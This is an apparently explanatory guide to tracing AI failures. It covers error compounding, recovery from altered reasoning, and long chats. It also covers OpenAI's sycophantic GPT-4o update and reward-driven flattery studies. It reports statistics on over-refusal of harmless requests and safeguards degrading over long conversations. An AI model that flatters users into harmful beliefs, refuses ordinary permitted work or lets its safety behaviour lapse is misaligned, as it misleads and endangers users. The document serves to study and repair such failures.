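Here e is the chance of an error at each token and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of containing no error, and a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance.

The arithmetic is right, but its assumptions may not hold. LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists two more: that the error rate is the same at every position, and that the model can never recover from an error.

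The error rate is certainly not the same everywhere. After "Treat the weeds", the word "with" is easy to predict and the name of the treatment is not. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite research in which only about 9% of tokens depended strongly on distant context. They divide an answer into k key tokens and n − k others, each group with its own error rate:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

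If nine tokens in 100 are key, with a 1% error rate on those and almost none on the rest, the chance of a correct answer is 91%. Most of the improvement comes from assuming fewer errors, which makes this a weaker reply to LeCun than it sounds. If the nine tokens together had the same average number of errors as before (one per 100 tokens), each would have an 11% error rate, and the chance of a correct answer would be about 35%.

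Long answers will avoid an exponential decline in reliability if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the parts of their formula together. If key tokens stay at 9% of the text, the decline is still exponential.

Errors aren't independent, since one mistake can lead to another. This makes bad answers worse, but it can also leave more answers with no errors. For example, if ten errors all occur in one answer instead of being spread across ten, the other nine answers have no errors.

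The assumption that matters most is the one about recovery. Suppose that an answer on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and that an answer in error gets back on track with probability r. The share of steps in error, s, settles where as many answers go wrong as recover:

(1 − s) × e = s × r, so s = e ÷ (e + r)

With e at 1% and r at 20%, s is 0.01 ÷ 0.21, or just under 5%.

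| Chance of recovery at each step | Share in error at step 100 | Share in error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.4% | 100% |
| 1% | 43.4% | 50% |
| 5% | 16.6% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Recovery raises the chance that the answer is on track when it ends, though the chance of getting through 100 steps without any error is still 37%. That may be good enough for a mathematics problem in which the model corrects a slip before giving the result, but not when the user has already acted on the first sentence of the answer or the model has deleted a file.

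### How often models recover

Researchers can test whether a model recovers from an early mistake by inserting one into its reasoning and letting it continue. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, did this with nine open reasoning models, using problems that all nine had solved. They cut each model's reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and altered it in one of seven ways, such as adding a wrong step or an invented fact. The model then continued eight times from each altered version.

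The models nearly always recovered, reaching the right answer in at least five of the eight runs. They did worse when the alteration came early, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. A wrong step also lengthened the reasoning by 9% to 32% in eight of the models and nearly quintupled it in the ninth.

Expressions of doubt, such as "wait", seem to play a part in whether a model checks itself. They became more common straight after an alteration to the reasoning. When the researchers instead paraphrased the earlier reasoning, keeping its content, 7.6% of the sentences that followed expressed doubt, about half the usual 15.3%. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than the deliberate errors did. Confident wording in the earlier text may therefore make a model less likely to check itself.

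The results probably overstate how well these models recover in practice. Every model could solve the problems used, and a model may detect another program's mistakes more easily than its own.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, also altered one step of correct reasoning and made the model continue. They found much lower rates of recovery in some models. The table shows the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer.

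| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9 | 12.4 | 5.1 |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 22.3 | 62.8 | 2.7 |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9 | 65.5 | 16.8 |

DeepSeek's model, the only one of the three trained specifically for reasoning, carried the fewest errors forward overall. Its figures come from a more selective set of examples, so the comparison is rough. Gemma and Llama carried more errors forward on tasks they found harder. On easy problems, Gemma often reached the right answer as if the altered step were not there.

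Position mattered here too. In Gemma, errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 27.4% for errors in the middle and 22.5% for errors three-quarters through. After an earlier error, the model had more steps in which to build on the mistake, although it also had more chances to notice it.

The figures for hard reasoning are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's results, two people who checked the labels found that 24% of the hard reasoning errors had carried forward, while the program had counted 44%. Even 24% is higher than the figures for the other two tasks in the same sample.

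*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tested four open models without reasoning training and found that they mostly failed to notice errors in their own working. Even when shown where the error was, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. A company that says its product corrects itself should therefore have tested whether it does so with the model it uses.

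### Evidence from long tasks

The argument about compounding matters most for long tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) describes a very simple long task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The model is given a list of words, each with a number beside it. On each turn, it receives one word and must add that word's number to a running total.

Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. So the error rate was rising as the task went on.

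To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start even when all the earlier replies were correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose. A wrong total did not automatically make the next turn wrong, because the researchers scored only whether the model had added the new number correctly to its previous total. The earlier mistakes therefore made new ones more likely, including in larger models.

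Models that reasoned before each reply did not show the effect, and they could also complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning could not complete four. Newer models have replaced all of these.

Sinha and colleagues also use LeCun's formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to one half is

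n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln(1 − e)

This gives 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 for 0.1%. A small improvement in a model that is already accurate can therefore let it finish much longer tasks.

Mistakes tend to cluster when AI agents carry out a series of actions, such as editing files. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software tasks, 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of steps that followed a correct one. In tasks that involved operating a computer, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some of this gap may arise because hard tasks produce more errors throughout.

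Applying the formula for s to the software figures, about 5% of steps would be wrong in the long run (0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.596)). Yet across all kinds of task, 69.5% of runs that contained a mistake never recovered to solve the task. An agent can return to correct steps without repairing the damage, so the share of wrong steps is a poor measure of whether it completed the task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent's run as sound, in error but recoverable, or failed. In its example, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ruining the run. If the agent never recovers, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. That share rises to about 31% with a 5% chance of recovery per step, and to about 77% with a 50% chance. The paper also cites results for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of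 the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looked at whole tasks instead of steps. He suggested that an agent's chance of failing might be constant for each minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then decline exponentially with task length, like the decline in LeCun's argument. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

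Ord changed his mind in 2026. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), he now thinks that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on. Later analyses had fitted the curve

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, s sets the time scale, and κ controls the shape. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is less than 1, it falls. Estimates for the best models ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. With κ at 0.7, the agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete about 16% of four-hour tasks.

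The same paper argues that the data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the curves combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that half the tasks have a 50% chance of failure each hour and the other half have a 10% chance. In the first hour, 30% of runs fail. Most of these failures are on the hard tasks, so the surviving runs are mainly on easy ones. The overall failure rate then falls to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third, even though the rate for each task stays the same. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to run the same task many times and record where each run fails.

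On current evidence, LeCun's formula poorly describes models that reason and can check their work, but the belief that errors have no lasting effect is no better supported. An investigator who hears either explanation should find out how often the product recovers from its mistakes on the kind of task that failed.

### Long conversations

In a chatbot, earlier replies are usually part of the input for the next one, so a mistake in one reply can affect later ones. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code. A simulated user gave the instructions either all at once or a piece at a time over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models did almost as well as with the original instructions,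 so rewording the instructions was not the main cause of the drop.

The models often guessed at missing details, offered a solution too soon and then kept relying on it after the user had supplied the real details. The two reasoning models in the study had the same problem. This does not necessarily conflict with the running-total experiment, where the model always had everything it needed for the next step. Reasoning may help a model avoid arithmetic errors without making it drop a wrong assumption about what the user wants.

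In February 2023, after users published strange and hostile replies from its new Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 turns per day, saying that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. It began to relax the limits within days.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that, as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period. OpenAI did not publish failure rates by conversation length, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is or when it begins.

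OpenAI published the statement on the day the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued the company in California. They allege that over months of conversations ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI has denied responsibility and said in a court filing that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. These are the two sides' claims, not court findings, and even if both are accurate, they do not establish whether the safeguards weakened because of the conversations' length, their content or something else.

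A failure late in a long chat can have several causes. The input is longer, the user may have changed the subject or pressed the same request repeatedly, and the software may have shortened or dropped the earliest messages. People who have long chats may also ask about different things than people who have short ones. Comparing failure rates in long and short chats therefore can't show that an early mistake caused the later failures.

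### Restarting from successive points

To find where an answer went wrong, an operator can keep the first part of the recorded text, let the model continue from there, and repeat this with more of the text each time.

1. Keep the input and settings fixed, as in the wording test. For a reasoning model, include the recorded reasoning, since the mistake may have started there.
2. Restart the answer from the beginning, then after the first sentence, after the second, and so on. Run each version the same number of times.
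3. Score every completed answer by the same rule and look for the point where the failure rate jumps.
4. Replace the suspect sentence with a correct one of similar length, leave the rest as it was, and restart again from the same point.

Suppose that an operator restarts the answer about the lawn 50 times from each point, with these invented results.

| Text kept | Dangerous answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
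| None | 2 |
| First sentence | 3 |
| First two sentences | 2 |
| First three sentences | 36 |
| First four sentences | 38 |

The answer went wrong in the third sentence. A jump from 2 in 50 to 36 in 50 is far too large to be due to chance.

The same failure rates give a rough upper limit on how likely the model was to write that sentence. The failure rate before a sentence is the average of the failure rates after every sentence the model might have written next, weighted by each sentence's probability. If 72% of runs fail after this sentence and the overall rate before it was 4%, the model would write it in at most about 6% of runs (0.04 ÷ 0.72). The 4% is based on only two failures in 50 runs, so a firm estimate would require more runs.

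If the model had failed in 36 of 50 runs with no text kept, the main cause would be in the input, such as the wording or the sources. If the number of failures had risen steadily from 2 to 36 over ten sentences, no single sentence would be the cause.

The fourth step checks whether the sentence itself caused the failures. If the failure rate falls back to about 4% after the replacement, the sentence was the cause. If the rate stays high, other parts of the text are also causing failures. This often happens when later sentences repeat the mistake, and the operator then has to replace those as well.

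To find the turn where a conversation went wrong, the operator restarts it at the beginning of successive replies. In a 64-turn chat, halving the range each time is faster than testing every reply. The operator asks the final question after the first 32 turns, then after 16 or 48 depending on the result, and finds the turn in six rounds. This shortcut works only if the failure rate rises once and stays high, so it can miss a mistake if the model recovered from it and later failed again.

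Later messages from the user can also stop making sense. If "it" in "How much of it should I use?" meant petrol in the original conversation, it has no referent in a version where the model recommended pulling up the weeds by hand. The operator can either score only the next reply or rewrite the question to fit both versions.

Finally, the operator should separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of length, as Sinha and colleagues did by supplying an error-free history. Suppose the final reply fails in 30 of 50 runs with the original conversation, 27 of 50 with the mistakes corrected, and 3 of 50 when the same question opens a new chat. The corrections barely reduced the failures, so the likely cause is the length of the conversation or something else in it. If the corrected conversation had failed in only 4 runs, the early mistakes would have been the cause.

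Outsiders usually can't restart a commercial product in the middle of an answer. Some apps let users edit an earlier message and continue from there, which allows a rough version of the test for conversations. Users can also ask the final question in a new chat, but this removes the mistake, the length and the rest of the context all at once. Some products also carry saved information about the user between conversations, so the new chat may not be completely fresh.

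## Dividing the cause among several faults

An investigator who runs all of these tests on one product may get several positive results. For example, rewording the question and replacing the retrieved pages may each make the bad answer rarer. Both findings can be right, because a failure often needs more than one fault.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a failure if the failure would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the failure. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) uses the example of a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the building has power, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People call the switch the cause because it is usually the last thing to change.

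Rothman and Greenland define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that makes an outcome inevitable, and they call each condition in the set a component cause. The same outcome can have several sufficient causes. Suppose an assistant recommends petrol as a weedkiller because the user asked a leading question, the search returned a page that recommends petrol, and no filter checked the answer. Removing any one of these conditions might have prevented that answer. But the model might recommend petrol on another occasion without the bad page, because of something it learned in training. The page was then necessary for the first failure but not for every failure of that kind.

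### A worked example with two faults

Suppose an operator tests a search assistant with neutral and leading versions of a question, using either the original sources or clean replacements. These failure rates are invented.

| | Clean sources | Original sources |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral wording** | 1% | 4% |
| **Leading wording** | 3% | 24% |

Neither fault is necessary for a failure, since 1% of runs fail without either. The two together are not sufficient, since 76% of runs with both produce an acceptable answer.

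Leading wording by itself adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, and the original sources by themselves add 3. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 6%. The actual rate is 18 points higher, and this excess is called the interaction:

24 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 18

The rate is also higher than it would be if the effects multiplied. Leading wording triples the failure rate and the original sources quadruple it, so multiplying the effects would give 12%. The actual rate may be higher because the leading question mentions a false claim that only the original sources support.

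Leading wording raises failures from 4% to 24% when tested with the original sources, and those sources raise failures from 3% to 24% when tested with the leading question. Someone who runs only one of these tests will probably blame whichever factor they varied. Rothman and Greenland describe two farmers in a similar position. Chickens develop yellow shanks only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains, sees the trait in only one, and concludes that it is genetic. Another keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some of the birds white corn, and concludes that diet is the cause. According to Rothman and Greenland, there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet.

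The shares of failures that each repair would prevent also overlap. With both faults present, neutral wording would prevent 20 of every 24 failures (83%) and clean sources would prevent 21 (88%). These shares add up to 171% because most of the failures needed both faults and are counted twice. A company therefore can't argue that if bad sources explain 88% of failures, wording explains at most 12%. Rothman and Greenland describe the same mistake in a dispute over an estimate that up to 40% of cancers were due to people's work. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that too little remained for work to explain that many.

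Estimating an interaction takes many runs. The 95% margin of error on the 18 points would be about 10 points either way with 100 runs of each combination, and about 5 with 400.

### What an equal division can tell an investigator

An investigator may still want figures that add up to the total increase of 23 points. One method is to introduce the faults in every possible order and average each fault's contribution. If the wording changes first, it adds 2 points and the sources then add 21. If the sources change first, they add 3 points and the wording then adds 20.

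Wording: (2 + 20) ÷ 2 = 11

Sources: (21 + 3) ÷ 2 = 12

This average is called the Shapley value. It treats the faults equally and can help an investigator decide which of many to study first. By this measure, wording and sources matter about equally in this example.

The share assigned to a fault does not predict how much repairing it would help. Switching to neutral wording while keeping the original sources would lower the failure rate by 20 points, not the 11 assigned to the wording. The division also adds half of the interaction, 9 points, to each fault's share, so the shares don't show that the faults interact.

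The result also depends on how the investigator counts the faults. Suppose the source problem consists of a false page and a ranking error that brings it to the top, and neither does any harm without the other. If the investigator counts these as two faults, the same method gives 7.5 points to each, and the share for wording falls from 11 to 8 even though the product has not changed.

Health researchers have the same difficulty when they divide the causes of illness among medical care, behaviour and living conditions. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* accepts such weights for rankings, provided that the people who use them admit they reflect value judgements, but calls them unsuitable for making policy. For the same reason, a company can't use the 11 and 12 points to show that its users bear 48% of the blame.

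### Why a missing safeguard differs from a trigger

Now suppose the operator adds a check that halts unsafe text, and the failure rate with both faults present falls from 24% to 8%. The check stops two-thirds of the failures, so its absence was a necessary condition for those failures.

Rothman and Greenland count the lack of a handrail, along with the ice, among the causes of a broken hip on an icy path. By their definition, a missing safeguard is as much a cause as a trigger, although the trigger sets off the failure and the missing safeguard only allows it to happen. In the example, the assistant has no check in any of the original four combinations, yet it fails only 1% of the time with neutral wording and clean sources.

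Removing parts of the input can reveal a trigger, but to find out whether a missing check contributed, the operator has to add one and rerun the saved inputs. The fall from 24% to 8% applies only when both faults are present, and the check might catch a different share of other failures. Testing all three factors fully would take eight combinations.

Every product lacks many possible safeguards, so an investigator needs a reason to call the absence of a particular one a fault. The company may have promised the safeguard, or competing products may have it. An earlier version may also have had the safeguard before someone removed it. In that case, the removal could explain why the failures began when they did, whereas the lack of a safeguard that never existed cannot explain a sudden start.

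### The flattering GPT-4o update

Some failures have causes other than wording, sources and word-by-word generation. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

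The user's wording clearly contributed to that failure, and a flattering first sentence may have shaped the rest of some replies. But people had been sending ChatGPT leading messages for years, and it had always generated its answers word by word, so neither factor explains why the behaviour became so much worse with one update. The replies also did not depend on a web search.

OpenAI attributed the problem to training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, software scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. If so, the update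 involved both an interaction between changes and a weakened safeguard.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's second, longer explanation is unusually detailed. Willison (2025) had found the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, "relatively thin", but compared the longer one to a good report on a service outage. However, OpenAI described its findings as an early assessment and published no failure rates for the separate changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the thumbs-up reward would have caused the problem by itself.

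MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed to a rival explanation, a change in the system prompt that may have caused the flattery. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, then began restoring the previous model on Monday. The edit shows that instructions could reduce the flattery, but not that earlier instructions had caused it. OpenAI could have distinguished between the two explanations by running both the old and new models with both the old and new prompts, as in the worked example's four-way comparison.

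An investigator can check whether the model itself is a cause by changing only the model version and keeping the input, retrieved documents and settings fixed. If the old version flatters users in 5 of 100 runs and the new one in 30 of 100, something about the model has changed. The test cannot show which part of its training was responsible.

### Training data or training rewards?

The UK guidance *AI Insights* gives several reasons to blame training data. It describes bias as unavoidable because models learn from human writing, which contains centuries of prejudice. It adds that text from some regions and groups dominates the data, and that internet material often includes hateful content.

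*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example answers, but before any training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many example answers as preference examples.

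The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might behave differently. Yang and colleagues also note that other companies' models wrote many of the example answers. Those models had already gone through preference training, so the examples may have passed on its effects.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how rewards can make the problem worse. In a simplified version of their mathematics, a model agrees with a user's false belief with probability p before training, and agreement earns d more reward than correction. If β is the strength of the training, the probability of agreement afterwards is

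p × exp(βd) ÷ (p × exp(βd) + 1 − p)

If p is 20% and both d and β are 1, agreement rises to 40%. Doubling β raises it to 65%. If correction earns the higher reward instead, so that d is −1, agreement falls to 8% when β is 1. A model that never agreed with false beliefs would not start doing so, because rewards in this formula only change how often existing behaviour occurs.

To find out how often real rewards favour agreement, the researchers wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and used publicly available reward models to score answers that agreed with the mistake and answers that corrected it. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

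The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because training data can give a model a tendency to flatter and a later reward can strengthen it. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy at each stage, while OpenAI was explaining a change between two versions of one model. Data shared by both versions could not have caused that change.

"Sycophancy" may also cover behaviours with different origins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards a wrong answer when the prompt included someone's claim that it was right. But those models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every version with later training changed its answers more often. An investigator should therefore identify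 which behaviour a product showed before blaming a stage of its training.

### Instructions and release decisions

The argument for blaming operators' instructions is that they can greatly change a model's outputs without retraining. *AI Insights* calls system instructions the most accessible place to intervene against bias, and OpenAI reported that editing its prompt reduced much of the harm from the GPT-4o update. xAI blamed added instructions for Grok's antisemitic replies, but did not report testing whether other models would have responded to them the same way.

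Others blame the decision to release a product. Axios' *OpenAI faces seven more suits over safety, mental health* (2025) reports allegations that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o and limited its safety testing. Arshad's *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025) reports that the lawyers for Adam Raine's family say they will prove OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market for profit. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* also argues that companies racing for market dominance give safety too little priority. The organisation advised the Raine family's lawyers, so it is not neutral.

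OpenAI's admission about the April 2025 update does not prove these claims, most of which concern the original release of GPT-4o a year earlier. Proof would require dated records of what testers found, what they had no time to test, and who decided to go ahead. It would also require evidence that more testing would probably have caught the fault.

A bad release decision does not compete with a technical explanation. Training can produce the fault, and the decision can expose users to it.

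### How explanations shift responsibility

Companies usually choose which of several true causes to mention, and each choice puts responsibility in a different place.

| Explanation | Who seems responsible | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| User misuse | The user | Full logs show the user getting round a safeguard that works in ordinary use |
| Bad sources | The pages' publishers | The saved pages contain the claim, and failures fall when good pages replace them |
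| A code error | The staff who made or approved one change | Failures begin with a dated change and stop when the old code runs on the same inputs |
| Faulty training | The model's developer | Two versions of the model behave differently with everything else fixed |

OpenAI used the first explanation in its response to the Raine family's lawsuit. TechSpot quotes its argument that "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" or improper use of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm, "in whole or in part". The family alleges that the product was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn parents of known dangers. A user may break a company's rules and a safeguard may also fail, so both claims can be true, as OpenAI's phrase "in part" allows. Blaming the user is much less convincing if the company foresaw the misuse or if ordinary requests also got round the safeguard.

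According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*, OpenAI also questioned whether any cause could be attributed to the death. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company says that the family's complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the court needs the full picture. This request is reasonable because excerpts cannot show how often the safeguards worked, but the full picture should also include the company's own test results.

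A company can also accept that its product played some part and still deny responsibility. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's response to a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The first point depends on what the user wrote and what OpenAI's monitoring detected, and the second is a question of law, so rerunning prompts cannot settle either.

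A company that blames its sources can hide its own choices. Google's summaries repeated conspiracy theories partly because the search matched the words in loaded queries, but Google designed the search and decided when to show a summary. By calling the queries "uncommon", Google also drew attention to the people asking. A code error sounds more like an accident, which is fair if restoring the old code fixes the problem, but someone still has to explain why no test or safeguard caught the error.

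Even the choice between two technical causes can shift responsibility. Yang and colleagues point out that blaming sycophancy on preference training tends to make users' tastes seem responsible, while blaming it on the selection of training data makes the developer seem responsible. But the developer is partly responsible in the first case too, because it decides how much weight to give users' ratings. OpenAI accepted this in its account of the GPT-4o update, writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

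Courts may obtain some of the evidence that outsiders lack. OpenAI reports that a California court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate lawsuits that eight state attorneys general announced against the company on 14 October 2026. Internal test results and messages from these cases could show what OpenAI knew before it released its models.

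## Choosing a repair and testing it

Once the tests have identified a cause, the operator must choose a repair. The easiest is often to undo a recent change, as xAI did when it deleted the instructions added to Grok. That works only if the product was sound before the change, and the other repairs all have drawbacks.

| Cause | Repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Some wordings get past a refusal | Train and test on several forms of each request | More runs, and often more refusals of harmless requests |
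| The model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Train on harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones | Some harmful requests get an answer |
| The search returns bad or one-sided pages | Show no summary, exclude some kinds of page or change the ranking | Fewer answers and less relevant pages |
| The model continues a bad answer | Train it to take text back | Computing time and a short delay |
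| Nothing halts a bad answer | Add a filter | Delay and false alarms |

A filter can also hide a fault without removing it. It may stop the assistant from recommending petrol for a weedy lawn while the page that recommends petrol stays at the top of the search results. The page can still do harm whenever the filter misses the advice.

### Repairs for wording

If a model refuses a harmful request in one wording and answers it in another, the developer can add reworded versions to the training examples. The tests should also include several wordings of each request, although testing five wordings takes five times as many runs as testing one. Some wordings should stay out of the training data. A model trained on one program's paraphrases may learn patterns specific to that program, and a test built with the same program would then overstate the improvement.

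Adding more safety examples to the training data does not always help. In preliminary experiments for *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models on an equal mix of safety and general examples. The models became much less helpful without becoming meaningfully safer, so the researchers limited safety examples to about one in ten.

Refusal training can also teach a model to refuse the harmless parts of harmful requests. Developers usually counter this by adding ordinary requests with helpful answers to the training data. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested closely matched requests instead. GPT-4o removed the harm from each harmful training request and kept everything else, so a request about stealing documents from a filing cabinet became one about retrieving them legally. The paper compared 248 of these requests with about 22,000 general ones.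 The table shows the percentages for a version of Llama 3 that initially had little tendency to refuse.

| Test | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful, refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

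The matched examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model also refused fewer of the harmful requests. The match had to be close, because refusals of everyday requests rose to 55–60% when the researchers used looser rewordings of the same 248 requests.

The comparison makes the repair look better than it is, because almost any change would improve a model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems. With a different training method, the general examples caused no refusals of mathematics problems and few refusals of everyday requests. The matched examples still reduced refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, from 98.5% to 57.1%, but the share of harmful requests not refused rose from 8.2% to 25.3%. The researchers detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which is a crude way to judge whether an answer is harmful.

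Another repair is OpenAI's safe-answer training. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a choice between full help and refusal works badly when the user's intent is unclear. Many biology questions, for example, have a safe general answer and a dangerous detailed one. Wording that disguises the user's intent should matter less under this approach, because the training scores the model's answer.

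### Google's repairs after the rocks and glue

In its May 2024 blog post, Google reported more than a dozen changes to AI Overviews. To stop some summaries from appearing, it improved its detection of nonsensical queries, restricted Overviews on queries where they had not proved helpful, and tightened the rules for health queries. It also limited the use of satire as a source and reduced the use of posts by ordinary users where these might mislead.

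Stopping summaries suits a data void like the question about rocks, while changing the sources suits a case like the pizza question, where good pages existed. But a user who gets no summary may miss a good answer, and limiting forum posts can remove useful first-hand advice. Google published no failure rates for each change, so outsiders cannot tell which ones helped.

Google also wrote that it doesn't simply "fix" queries one by one. The glue case shows that blocking individual queries can miss similar ones. According to the technology site 9to5Google, Google had stopped showing Overviews for the queries that triggered the advice to put glue on pizza. Then the developer Colin McMillen searched for "how much glue to add to pizza", and an Overview recommended glue again, this time citing news articles about the original mistake. The Verge got the same result. By the time 9to5Google tried the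 query, Google had apparently switched off the Overview for that one too.

Switching off the first queries had not fixed the cause, which was that the system could not reliably distinguish a page that recommends something from a page that reports someone else's bad recommendation. The new query was worded as if glue belongs on pizza, and its words matched news articles that quoted the advice to mock it. Deleting the original Reddit joke probably would not have helped either, because the articles had already copied it.

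After repairing the lawn assistant, an operator can test the repair by adding an article headlined "Chatbot tells gardeners to use petrol" to the retrieved pages and asking how much petrol a lawn needs. If the assistant gives a quantity, the repair has failed.

### Changing the balance of the sources

When one-sided documents make answers biased, the operator can change which documents reach the model. The 2025 fairness study did this by retraining the retriever or filtering its results. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) changed the document ranking instead.

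They used questions with two equally good answers, such as whether Plato or Susanne Langer was a philosopher whose work had impact. The bias score R is the share of answers that favour the woman minus the share that favour the man, so it runs from −1 to 1. The researchers varied the documents at each position in the model's input and fitted the formula

R = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + b

E₁ is the balance of the documents in first place across all the questions, on the same scale from −1 to 1. The weight w₁ is how strongly that position affects the answers, and the last term, b, is mainly the model's own leaning. A program called FARO then picks the most relevant documents that keep the predicted R between −0.1 and 0.1.

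Equal numbers of documents may not be enough. Suppose a model reads two documents, with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 0.3 and b = −0.2. With balanced documents, R is still −0.2. Bringing R to zero requires a balance of 0.25 at both positions, so 62.5% of the documents must be about women.

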